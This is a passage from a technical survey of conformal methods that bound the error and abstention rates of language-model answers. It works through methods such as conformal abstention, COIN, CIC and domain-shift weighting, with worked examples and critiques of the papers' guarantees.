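| Error rate among answers: the share of the answers given that are wrong | 60 / 300 | 20% |
| Withholding rate: the share of correct answers that the system withholds | 360 / 600 | 60% |

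The overall error rate is the error rate among answers multiplied by the answer rate, here 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06. Someone told that the error rate is 6% may expect 94% of the answers to be right, but only 80% are.

### Conformal risk control

Split conformal prediction limits how often a prediction set misses the correct answer. *Conformal Risk Control* (2022) extends it to other kinds of error. The user defines a loss between 0 and 1 for each question and a setting λ that makes the system more cautious as it rises. With Lₙ(λ) for the average loss on n calibration questions, the method picks the smallest λ for which:

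n/(n + 1) × Lₙ(λ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

The expected loss on a new question is then at most α. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, the main conditions are that the questions are exchangeable and that raising λ never raises the loss on any question.

The term 1/(n + 1) comes from assuming that the new question has the worst possible loss, which is 1. To see why this is enough, suppose the user knew the new question's true loss and picked the smallest λ at which the average loss over all n + 1 questions is at most α. By exchangeability, the new question's expected loss at that λ would also be at most α. The real rule uses a loss of 1 in place of the true loss, so it gives the same λ or a more cautious one, which cannot raise the loss.

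*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) defines the loss as 1 if the system gives a wrong answer, and 0 if it gives a right one or abstains. If the system gives w wrong answers on n calibration questions, the condition becomes (w + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α. With 999 calibration questions and an α of 0.06, the system can use the most permissive threshold that lets through at most 59 wrong answers. This limits the share of wrong answers among all questions, including those where the system abstains.

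Like the split conformal guarantee, this guarantee holds only on average over calibration sets. With an α of 0.05, a general inequality implies only that the true error rate reaches 50% for at most one calibration set in ten. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues get a stronger result by splitting the calibration data into parts, computing a threshold on each with a slightly larger correction, and using the strictest threshold. With three parts, the overall error rate is at most 2.7 times α for at least 95% of calibration sets. To keep the error rate below 5% with that level of confidence, a user would have to set α at about 1.8%.

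Conformal abstention was tested with Gemini Pro, counting false answers as hallucinations. The score is the number of sampled answers that agree with the chosen one, as judged by the model itself. A grey-box version asks the model how many samples match and averages the possible replies, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives "8" a probability of 0.5, "7" 0.3 and "6" 0.2, the score is 7.3. This version produces fewer ties than whole-number scores and needs fewer calls to the model than comparing every pair of answers.

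The method kept the error rate within its limit on both datasets. On Temporal Sequences, where answers can be long, it abstained much less often than methods based on log-probability. On TriviaQA, where answers are short, it did about as well as those methods. This fits the evidence that length distorts the total log-probability. The TriviaQA labels were lenient, however, because they depended on how many of the reference answer's words appeared in the response. For example, "Paris or Lyon" would count as correct if the reference was "Paris".

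### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value measures how unusual a new answer's score is compared with a calibration sample:

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as extreme) / (n + 1)

The null hypothesis is that the new answer comes from the same population as the calibration answers. If it does, the probability that p ≤ α is at most α, by the rank argument behind split conformal prediction. Which error this limits depends on whether the user calibrates on correct answers or on hallucinations.

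| | Calibration on correct answers | Calibration on hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Null hypothesis | The new answer is correct | The new answer is a hallucination |
| Extreme scores | High uncertainty | Low uncertainty |
| If p is at or below α | Abstain | Answer |
| What the method limits to α | The share of correct answers withheld | The share of hallucinations given as answers |

The two tests can lead to different decisions about the same answer. Suppose the answer's uncertainty score is 0.3 and α is 0.05. If 40 of 99 correct calibration answers have a score of at least 0.3, p is 0.41, which is above α, so this test gives the system no reason to withhold the answer. If 20 of 99 hallucinations have a score of 0.3 or less, p is 0.21, which is also above α. This test therefore can't rule out a hallucination, and the system abstains.

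FactTest, a method from 2024, tests the null hypothesis that the model cannot answer the question correctly. It limits how often the system answers when this hypothesis is true. This also limits the share of all questions that the system answers wrongly, but not the share of wrong answers among those it gives. Suppose a model generates answers to 1,000 questions, and 900 are hallucinations. If the system gives the user 45 of these (5%) and 30 of the 100 correct answers, 45 of the 75 answers the user sees (60%) are wrong.

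#### A score based on semantic entropy

Karimi, Meyappan and Samavi (2026), in *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy*, calibrate on correct answers. Their method, ACSE, starts from the semantic entropy u of ten samples, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It then raises the score by a factor λ between 1 and 2, which is larger when the main group is small or loosely connected:

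adjusted score = λu / [1 + (λ − 1)u]

In one example, nine of ten sampled answers give Sydney as the capital of Australia and one gives Canberra. The entropy is 0.55, just below a threshold of 0.58, but the adjustment raises it to 0.62 and the system abstains. If all ten samples had said Sydney, the adjustment would leave the score at 0, and the system would give the wrong answer.

The theorem proves that the system accepts a correct answer with a probability of at least 1 − α. This limits how often the system withholds correct answers, but not how many wrong answers it accepts. The theorem therefore doesn't establish the limit on the error rate among accepted answers that the abstract claims.

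| α | Questions answered | Wrong among answers | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 4.4% | 97% |
| 0.10 | 76% | 8.8% | 92% |
| 0.20 | 89% | 17.8% | 84% |

The measured errors among answers are below α, but the results don't fit the stated rule. Under that rule, a larger α lowers the threshold, so the system should answer fewer questions. In the table, the system answers more questions as α increases, yet it keeps a smaller share of the correct answers. Moving a single threshold on one score cannot produce both changes on the same questions. The table is therefore weak evidence about how many answers ACSE would let through.

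### Combining several scores

A user who doesn't know which score works best can compute a p-value for each. Abstaining whenever any of four p-values is below 0.10 could withhold up to 40% of the correct answers, because each test adds its own false alarms. Li, Magesh and Veeravalli (2025), in *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing*, correct for this. They sort the K p-values and flag the question if, for some j, the j-th smallest is at or below:

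(j/K) × α / [(1 + ε)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/K)]

Here ε allows for the limited size of the calibration set. If ε is negligible, the cut-offs for four scores and an α of 0.10 are 0.012, 0.024, 0.036 and 0.048. P-values of 0.020, 0.022, 0.30 and 0.50 lead to a flag because the second smallest, 0.022, is below its cut-off of 0.024, even though the smallest, 0.020, is above its cut-off of 0.012.

The paper states its null hypothesis as the question being likely to produce a hallucination, but its method uses the opposite one. It calibrates on questions that the model answers correctly and limits how many of these it flags. A question counted as correctly answered if at least 18 of 20 sampled answers had a ROUGE-L score above 0.3.

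The table shows the percentage of hallucination-prone questions caught when 10% of the other questions are also flagged, averaged over four open-weight models. The spectral score measures how closely the samples resemble one another, and alpha semantic entropy groups the samples differently.

| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 53% | 81% |
| Word overlap between samples | 62% | 44% |
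| Spectral score | 64% | 86% |
| Alpha semantic entropy | 66% | 85% |
| All four combined | 65% | 87% |

The combination performs about as well as the best single scores. Like the tuned averages of Bouchard and Chauhan, it mainly helps by protecting against choosing a bad score, such as word overlap on TriviaQA. The experiments do not test the theoretical guarantee directly. Li and colleagues chose the cut-off empirically to reach the 10% rate, and they acknowledge that 1,000 calibration questions are too few for a strong guarantee.

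### Limiting errors among the answers given

Most users care about the error rate among answers, because they see only the answers the system gives. The original form of conformal risk control cannot limit this rate directly, because a stricter threshold can raise it. If two of ten answers are wrong and a stricter threshold removes a correct one, the error rate rises from 20% to 22%. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) extends the theory to such cases and applies it to image classifiers that can abstain.

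#### Conformal alignment

Conformal alignment, which Gui and colleagues introduced in 2024, chooses which answers in a batch to give. It trains a model to predict whether an answer is acceptable and computes a conformal p-value for each new answer, which is small if the answer looks better than most unacceptable ones. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the m p-values and finds the largest j for which the j-th smallest is at most αj/m. The system gives the j answers with the smallest p-values.

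For example, suppose five new answers have p-values of 0.01, 0.03, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.60. With an α of 0.10, the cut-offs are 0.02, 0.04, 0.06, 0.08 and 0.10, so the system gives the first three answers. The method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong answers among those selected. If the system selects no answers from a batch, that batch's share counts as zero.

Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) object in *COIN* that this method rejects many correct answers and is slow, because it compares every new answer with the whole calibration set. Rejecting correct answers is the more serious problem, since comparing numbers takes much less time than generating an answer.

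#### COIN

COIN computes a fixed threshold in advance. For each candidate threshold, it counts the m calibration answers at or below it and the w wrong ones among them. It then computes the Clopper–Pearson upper limit, which is the error rate R that satisfies:

P(Binomial(m, R) ≤ w) = δ

This is the binomial test of Quach and colleagues, applied only to the answers that pass the threshold. COIN uses the largest threshold whose upper limit is at most α. The stated guarantee is that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set, the error rate among answers is at most α.

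With a δ of 0.05, if 300 calibration answers pass a threshold and 60 of them (20%) are wrong, the upper limit on the error rate is about 24%. That is too high to certify a 20% error rate. Certifying a 5% rate takes at least 59 answers, even if none are wrong.

COIN works with any uncertainty score, including those based on token probabilities. Wang and colleagues tested it with five language models on two sets of text questions, and with five other models on questions about images. They report that it stayed within the chosen error rates and kept considerably more correct answers than conformal alignment.

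#### CIC

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the same upper limit in a method called CIC. They score each question by semantic entropy over ten samples. If no threshold passes, CIC reports that the requested error rate is unattainable. The table shows averages over 100 random splits into calibration and test questions, except that the answer rates cover only the splits in which CIC found a threshold.

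| Model and questions | Wrong if it answers everything | Answered, 10% limit | Wrong among answers, 10% limit | Answered, 5% limit | Splits with no threshold, 5% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B, TriviaQA | 8.8% | 99.9% | 8.8% | 62% | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TriviaQA | 11.5% | 94% | 9.0% | 72% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, TriviaQA | 16.3% | 52% | 8.6% | 24% | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CommonsenseQA | 27.1% | 61% | 9.0% | 39% | 0 |
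| Vicuna-13B, CommonsenseQA | 34.7% | 13% | 7.1% | 4% | 86 |

How often a model must abstain to meet an error limit depends heavily on the model. With a 10% limit, Qwen2.5-14B can answer almost everything because its error rate is already below the limit, while Vicuna-13B has to abstain on 87% of the multiple-choice questions. The TriviaQA results may be too favourable, because an answer counted as correct if its similarity to the reference was at least 0.6, which could let some wrong answers pass.

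The choice of upper limit also matters. Dong and Shinnou tried a simpler one based on Hoeffding's inequality, which adds √(ln(1/δ) / 2m) to the observed error rate. For the 300 answers with 60 errors, this gives 27% instead of 24%. With a 5% target on TriviaQA, the Hoeffding limit yielded no threshold in any split for six of the seven models. The Clopper–Pearson limit yielded one in at least some splits for every model.

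The theorem requires a list of K thresholds fixed in advance and divides δ by K to correct for testing many of them. In their experiments, Dong and Shinnou instead tried every observed score as a threshold, without dividing δ. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, which tests thresholds in a set order and stops at the first failure. But their algorithm doesn't stop at the first failure, so the theorem doesn't cover the version they tested.

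The average error rate was still below the target in nearly all settings. One exception was Vicuna-13B on CommonsenseQA with the 5% target, where the error rate averaged 5.5% over the 14 splits that produced a threshold. This is consistent with the theorem, which counts a split with no threshold as a success. When few calibrations pass, those that do are more likely to have passed by luck.

### Why the answer rate matters

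An error rate is informative only alongside the answer rate, because a system can meet a limit on wrong answers by rarely answering. If it never answers, its overall error rate is zero. On 1,000 questions, a 6% overall error rate could mean that 60 of 900 answers were wrong, or that the system gave only 60 answers and all were wrong. A limit on the withholding rate has the opposite weakness, since a system can meet it by answering every question, however many answers are wrong.

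Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, fix the answer rate first. To answer about 30% of questions, they set the threshold near the 30th percentile of all the calibration scores. They then derive a lower bound on the share of answers that are right:

share right ≥ (share of correct answers kept × accuracy) / (answer rate + 1/(n + 1))

In the example with 1,000 questions, the system keeps 40% of the correct answers, the model's accuracy is 60% and the answer rate is 30%, so the bound is just under 80%. The proof uses the accuracy measured on the calibration questions as the true accuracy. With 100 calibration questions, the measured accuracy could easily be off by five percentage points, so the bound is more an estimate than a strict guarantee.

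The method's main score needs white-box access because it measures how the model's hidden states change from layer to layer. With this score, an average of 75% of the answers given across six datasets were correct. The method also works with perplexity, which a grey-box user can compute. In a test of the perplexity version with Gemma-3-4B on simple factual questions, both the answer rate and the share of correct answers exceeded their bounds at a wide range of thresholds.

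A score that better separates correct answers from wrong ones lets the system answer more questions at the same error limit. Token probabilities can help when agreement between samples is too coarse a score. Even the strictest threshold on semantic entropy accepts every question whose samples all agree. If 8% of these unanimous answers are wrong, calibration cannot reliably certify a 5% error rate at any semantic entropy threshold. Ranking the unanimous answers by log-probability would allow stricter thresholds, though it would not remove errors the model makes with high certainty.

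## What the guarantees leave out

A conformal guarantee holds on average over questions and calibration sets. It requires new questions to be exchangeable with the calibration questions, and the calibration labels define what counts as correct. The calculation looks the same when the questions aren't exchangeable or the labels are wrong, so users may not notice either problem.

### Averages over questions

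Conformal prediction guarantees only marginal coverage, which is an average over all questions. Suppose 90% of questions are easy and 10% are hard, and prediction sets contain the correct answer for 94% of the easy questions and 54% of the hard ones. Overall coverage is 0.9 × 94% + 0.1 × 54% = 90%, so a 90% guarantee holds. But someone who asks only hard questions gets a set without the correct answer almost half the time. Conditional coverage would mean 90% coverage for each kind of question or, ideally, for each individual question.

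No useful method can guarantee this for every individual question without further assumptions. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) credit this result to Vovk and to Foygel Barber and colleagues in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling*. If a question is so rare that it will almost certainly be missing from the calibration set, the calibration data would look the same whichever candidate answer were correct. A method that guarantees 90% coverage on that question must therefore include each candidate at least 90% of the time. With four options, its sets would contain at least 3.6 candidates on average, and random scores would already give sets of that size.

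Conformal prediction can achieve coverage within each category of question if the user sorts the calibration questions by category and computes a separate threshold for each. The usual rank argument then applies within each one, but the user has to know the category of every new question and have enough labelled examples of each.

Rubashevskii, Piatrashyn and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, developed a method that doesn't need the category. It has three steps:

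1. Convert each prompt into 32 numbers that represent its meaning.
2. Use part of the labelled data to train a small network that predicts a suitable threshold for a prompt.
3. Divide each uncertainty score by the prediction for its prompt, and calibrate one threshold for these ratios on other labelled data.

A poor prediction makes coverage uneven but can't break the marginal guarantee, because the same network adjusts the calibration scores and the new ones.

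The test used long answers in eight categories, such as biographies and landmarks, with 300 answers per category. The system removed doubtful claims, and the target was for 80% of the filtered answers to contain no false claim. It scored claims by claim-conditioned probability, which had outperformed five other scores based on token probabilities.

| Threshold | Needs the category | Mistral 7B, lowest and highest category | Average distance from 80% | Gemma-3 12B, lowest and highest category | Average distance from 80% |
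|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for all prompts | No | 73.3%, 85.6% | 3.6 points | 65.1%, 87.7% | 6.5 points |
| Adaptive | No | 79.0%, 81.5% | 0.9 points | 77.7%, 81.4% | 0.9 points |
| Cherian and colleagues' method | Yes | 80.5%, 82.4% | 1.6 points | 81.2%, 82.8% | 2.1 points |
| One per category | Yes | 79.7%, 80.8% | 0.3 points | 79.3%, 81.0% | 0.5 points |

These figures are averages over 100 random splits of the data. The adaptive method's result for a category had a standard deviation of about 5 to 6 points across splits, compared with 3 to 5 for the single threshold. Part of this variation comes from the small test samples of about 90 answers per category. Even so, a user who calibrates only once could miss the target for a category by several points. With Mistral, the single and adaptive thresholds each removed more than 80% of the claims in every category and left fewer than four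 per answer.

### Conditional calibration

Gibbs and colleagues developed a more general method, in which the threshold depends on features of the question that the user chooses, such as its topic or the entropy of the sampled answers. The method fits the threshold as a weighted sum of the features. With u for the amount by which a calibration score exceeds the threshold, and a coverage target of 90%, it minimises the total of the following loss:

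- 0.9 × u, if the score is above the threshold
- 0.1 × |u|, if the score is below it

The fit penalizes a score above the threshold nine times as heavily as one equally far below, so the best fit leaves about 90% of the scores at or below the threshold. If the only feature is a constant, the fit gives the ordinary conformal threshold. To make the guarantee exact, the method includes the new question in the fit and considers each value its unknown score could take.

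The resulting guarantee covers any group of questions that the features can represent, including overlapping groups, but no others. If the features contain only the topic, for example, coverage could still be much lower for long questions than for short ones.

Ye and colleagues' method, CFC, applies this idea to prediction sets of sampled answers. For each TriviaQA question, they sampled up to 20 answers from Llama-3-8B and scored them with a separate verifier. The table shows the results for a coverage target of 70%. The last row, CFC-P-F, is a version with a safety margin to account for the limited size of the calibration set.

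| Method | Overall coverage | Coverage in the worse of two groups | Answers per set |
|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 69.5% | 49.3% | 0.90 |
| Learned threshold, no conformal correction | 69.5% | 68.7% | 0.97 |
| CFC | 68.4% | 62.8% | 0.88 |
| CFC-P-F | 70.0% | 69.2% | 0.99 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from letting the threshold vary, since the learned threshold, with no conformal correction, did almost as well as CFC-P-F. Plain CFC fell further short at stricter targets, with 76.2% coverage for a target of 80%. A likely reason is that CFC, as tested, discards every answer sampled after the best-scoring one, which can include the correct answer. The theorem doesn't account for this step.

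CFC's coverage also depends on the choice of features. When Ye and colleagues used only the entropy of the answers, coverage in the worse group was 45.1%, lower than with a single threshold. They also used their chosen features to define the two groups, so the table shows only that CFC can correct the differences it was designed to correct. On grade-school mathematics problems, CFC-P-F raised coverage in the worst of five difficulty groups from 80% to 89%, still below the 95% target.

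### Variation between calibration sets

The guarantee also averages over the calibration sets a user might have drawn. A calibration set that happens to contain too many easy questions gives a threshold that is too low, which reduces the coverage of every later prediction set that uses it.

If the questions are independent and no scores are tied, the coverage that results from a particular calibration set follows a beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, where the threshold is the k-th smallest of n scores. When (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, its standard deviation is:

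√(α(1 − α) / (n + 2))

The table gives the spread for a target of 90%.

| Calibration questions | Standard deviation | Range that contains 90% of calibration sets |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 6.5 points | 77% to 98% |
| 99 | 3.0 points | 85% to 94% |
| 999 | 0.9 points | 88.4% to 91.5% |
| 9,999 | 0.3 points | 89.5% to 90.5% |

Halving the spread in coverage takes about four times as many calibration questions. With 99 questions, 46% of calibration sets give coverage below 90%. Dividing the data into groups increases the spread. If 1,000 questions are split into ten equal groups, coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points in each group, compared with 1 point for the full set.

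A user who wants more certainty can choose a higher threshold. For at least a 95% chance of 90% coverage, the user would take the 95th smallest of 99 scores instead of the 90th, or about the 915th of 999 instead of the 900th. The margin in CFC-P-F has the same purpose. In theory, it shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, but the proof also requires that the scores vary smoothly.

### When new questions differ from the calibration questions

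Exchangeability can fail in several ways:

- **New topics.** Users may ask about subjects on which the model is less accurate.
- **Changed prompts.** A new instruction can change the token probabilities even if the questions stay the same.
- **Model updates.** A provider may replace the model without changing its name, so the calibration scores describe a model no longer in use.
- **Conversations.** Later questions depend on earlier answers, and users may ask more follow-up questions when an answer looks wrong.

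An update can reduce coverage even if it makes the model more accurate. Suppose a threshold calibrated for 90% coverage keeps every option with a probability of at least 0.20. If the new model gives nearly all its probability to one option, each set contains only that option, and coverage equals the model's accuracy. If its accuracy is 80%, coverage falls from 90% to 80%. The safest remedy is to recalibrate after every change of prompt or model, and to label a few recent answers regularly to detect changes that the provider doesn't announce. For conversations, one can treat each as a single calibration example and use its worst score.

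The best measurements of lost coverage concern changes of topic between calibration and testing. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) tests 16 open-weight models on all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, calibrating on the first subject in each pair and testing on the second. The coverage target was 90%. Every model's coverage was well below that on some pairs, and several models fell short on more than half.

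*SConU* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calibrated Llama-3.1-8B on psychology questions with a permitted error rate of 28%, because the sampling ceiling ruled out stricter limits. With that calibration, 83% of the prediction sets for mathematics questions missed the correct answer.

#### Weighting the calibration questions

DS-CP, the method that Lin and colleagues propose, gives more weight to calibration questions that resemble the new ones. It first converts the old and new questions into embeddings and trains a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier gives a calibration question a probability p of being new, its weight is:

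w = p / (1 − p) × (number of old questions / number of new questions)

The threshold is then the smallest score such that calibration questions scoring at or below it have at least 90% of the total weight. The total includes a weight for the new question, set to the largest calibration weight.

Suppose there are 80 history questions and 20 harder law questions in the calibration set, but new questions come equally from both subjects. If the weights are estimated perfectly, each history question has a weight of 0.625 and each law question has a weight of 2.5. If every law score is higher than every history score, the ordinary threshold is the 11th smallest law score, and coverage on the new questions is about 76%. The weighted threshold is the 17th smallest law score, which raises coverage to about 90%.

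Weighting reduces the effective sample size, because a few heavily weighted questions provide less information than many equally weighted ones. The effective sample size is (Σw)² / Σw², which is 64 in this example instead of 100. Weighting also can't correct for a topic that is missing from the calibration set.

In the experiments, DS-CP raised median coverage for all 16 models while making the sets only moderately larger. Coverage improved most for the pairs where it had been lowest. Lin and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the method adapts to the shift instead of just enlarging every set, but part of this pattern is unavoidable because coverage that is already high has little room to rise.

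DS-CP replaces exchangeability with the assumption that questions with similar embeddings have similar scores in both domains. It also needs a batch of unlabelled questions from the new domain. Lin and colleagues prove that coverage is at least 90% minus a term that measures how far the assumption fails. Nobody can calculate that term without correct answers from the new domain, so the user doesn't know how much coverage the theorem guarantees.

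#### Screening out unusual questions

SConU instead withholds answers to questions on which the model is unusually uncertain. It computes a conformal p-value from the entropy of the model's answers. If few calibration questions have entropy as high, the p-value is small and the system gives no answer. After this screening, the error rate on the mathematics questions fell from 83% to 15%, but the 15% covers only the questions that passed. When the calibration questions came from psychology or biology, a stricter version produced sets with exactly one option and mostly no errors, which suggests that it let through mainly easy questions.

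The method assumes that a question unlike those in the calibration set will have high entropy. But a model may give a wrong answer with low entropy on a new topic, and the question then passes the test. Passing therefore doesn't prove that a question is exchangeable with the calibration questions. The test also rejects some ordinary questions by chance, about 5% if the p-value cut-off is 0.05.

### Wrong labels in the calibration set

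If a judge model labels the calibration answers, the guarantee applies to the judge's labels. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) makes the same point about image classifiers, whose guarantee holds for the labels used in calibration even if those labels are wrong.

A judge's mistakes can distort the measured error rate. Llama-3-8B, one of the judges tested by Valjakka and colleagues, caught 35% of the hallucinations and wrongly rejected 5% of the correct answers when given the prompt about factual correctness. If a system gave 1,000 answers, 160 of them false, a judge with those rates would mark 56 of the false answers and 42 of the correct ones as wrong. The measured error rate would be about 10%, while the true rate would be 16%.

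A strict judge has the opposite effect. GPT-5.4 caught 88% of the hallucinations with that prompt but rejected 15% of the correct answers, so a true error rate of 6.6% would look like 20%. If the judge's rates are known, the true error rate is:

(measured error rate − share of correct answers rejected) / (share of false answers caught − share of correct answers rejected)

This formula assumes that the judge is equally reliable on the answers that pass the threshold. It may be less reliable on them, because false answers that pass are likely to be the most plausible ones.

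#### Random mistakes

Several studies found that wrong labels do little harm to the guarantee. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) concludes that, apart from some adversarial cases, wrong labels usually make prediction sets larger than necessary. This is because a wrong label usually fits the question worse than the correct one, which raises the threshold.

Systems that can abstain become too cautious when some of their calibration labels are wrong. *IntroConformal* (2026) filters claims that vision-language models make about images. After a random 15% of its calibration labels were flipped, its error rate fell from 5.4% to below 0.1%, but its abstention rate rose from 25% to 77%. *SCOPE* (2026), in which judge models choose the better of two answers or abstain, reports the same pattern. With 20% of labels flipped, the error rate stayed below the 10% limit, but in many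 settings the judges abstained on almost every comparison.

These results depend on the labeling mistakes being random. When most answers are correct, random flips mainly turn correct answers into apparent errors. If 5% of answers are false, flipping 15% of the labels raises the apparent error rate to 18.5%. A lenient judge instead marks false answers as correct, and *IntroConformal* acknowledges that this bias could produce a threshold that allows too many errors.

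It therefore helps to check which mistakes a judge makes. When people checked GPT-4o's labels in the study by Rubashevskii and colleagues, most disagreements were over correct claims that GPT-4o had rejected. This is the safer kind of mistake, but the check covered only 40 claims.

#### Correcting for known mistakes

*Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) corrects the threshold when a known share ε of the labels have been replaced by random ones. For each possible threshold, true coverage is:

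(coverage of the noisy labels − ε × coverage of random labels) / (1 − ε)

Suppose ε is 0.2, and at some threshold the sets contain 82% of the noisy labels and half of the options on average. A random label is then in the set 50% of the time, so random labels contribute 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 to the measured coverage, and true coverage is (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 90%. Without the correction, the user would raise the threshold until the sets contained 90% of the noisy labels, making the sets larger than necessary.

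The rate of label noise is known when someone adds the noise deliberately to protect privacy, as in *Privacy-Preserving Conformal Prediction Under Local Differential Privacy* (2025). A judge model's mistakes depend on the question and the wording of the answer, so correcting for them with a noise rate would be unreliable. It is better to calibrate on human labels, even if there are only a few hundred.

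### Calibrating without correctness labels

Pang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Conformal Inference*, propose a calibration method that needs neither token probabilities nor correctness labels. It samples n responses to a question, converts them into embeddings, and gives each one an atypicality score:

atypicality = 1 − √(Σⱼ cos² θᵢⱼ) / √n

Here θᵢⱼ is the angle between the embeddings of responses i and j, and the sum includes response i itself. A response scores 0 if all the others have the same embedding as it does. Suppose three of four responses give Sydney as the capital of Australia and one gives Canberra, and that the embeddings of the two answers are at right angles. Each wrong response then scores 0.13, and the correct one scores 0.50.

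The method calibrates a threshold on these scores and keeps the responses at or below it. With an α of 0.05, a new response from the same source is guaranteed at least a 95% chance of being kept. This guarantee is about whether a response is typical of the model, not whether it is true. If 30% of a model's responses are wrong and the filter removes at most 5% of all responses, at least 26% of the remaining ones are still wrong.

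Across four question-answering datasets and two variants, the responses the filter kept were closer to the reference answers than those it discarded. But Pang and colleagues had added noisy outliers to the responses, and a filter for atypical responses should find those more easily than a model's ordinary mistakes. Coverage also fell short on one dataset, at 89% against a target of 95%, which Pang and colleagues attribute to small sets of responses that were too similar.

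An additional step, called conformal alignment, connects the filter to correctness. It uses reference answers to set the filter's strictness so that, with probability at least 1 − α, the worst kept responses are closer to the reference than the worst discarded ones. The filter needs reference answers for calibration but not for new questions. The guarantee only compares the two groups, so it can hold even when every kept response is false.
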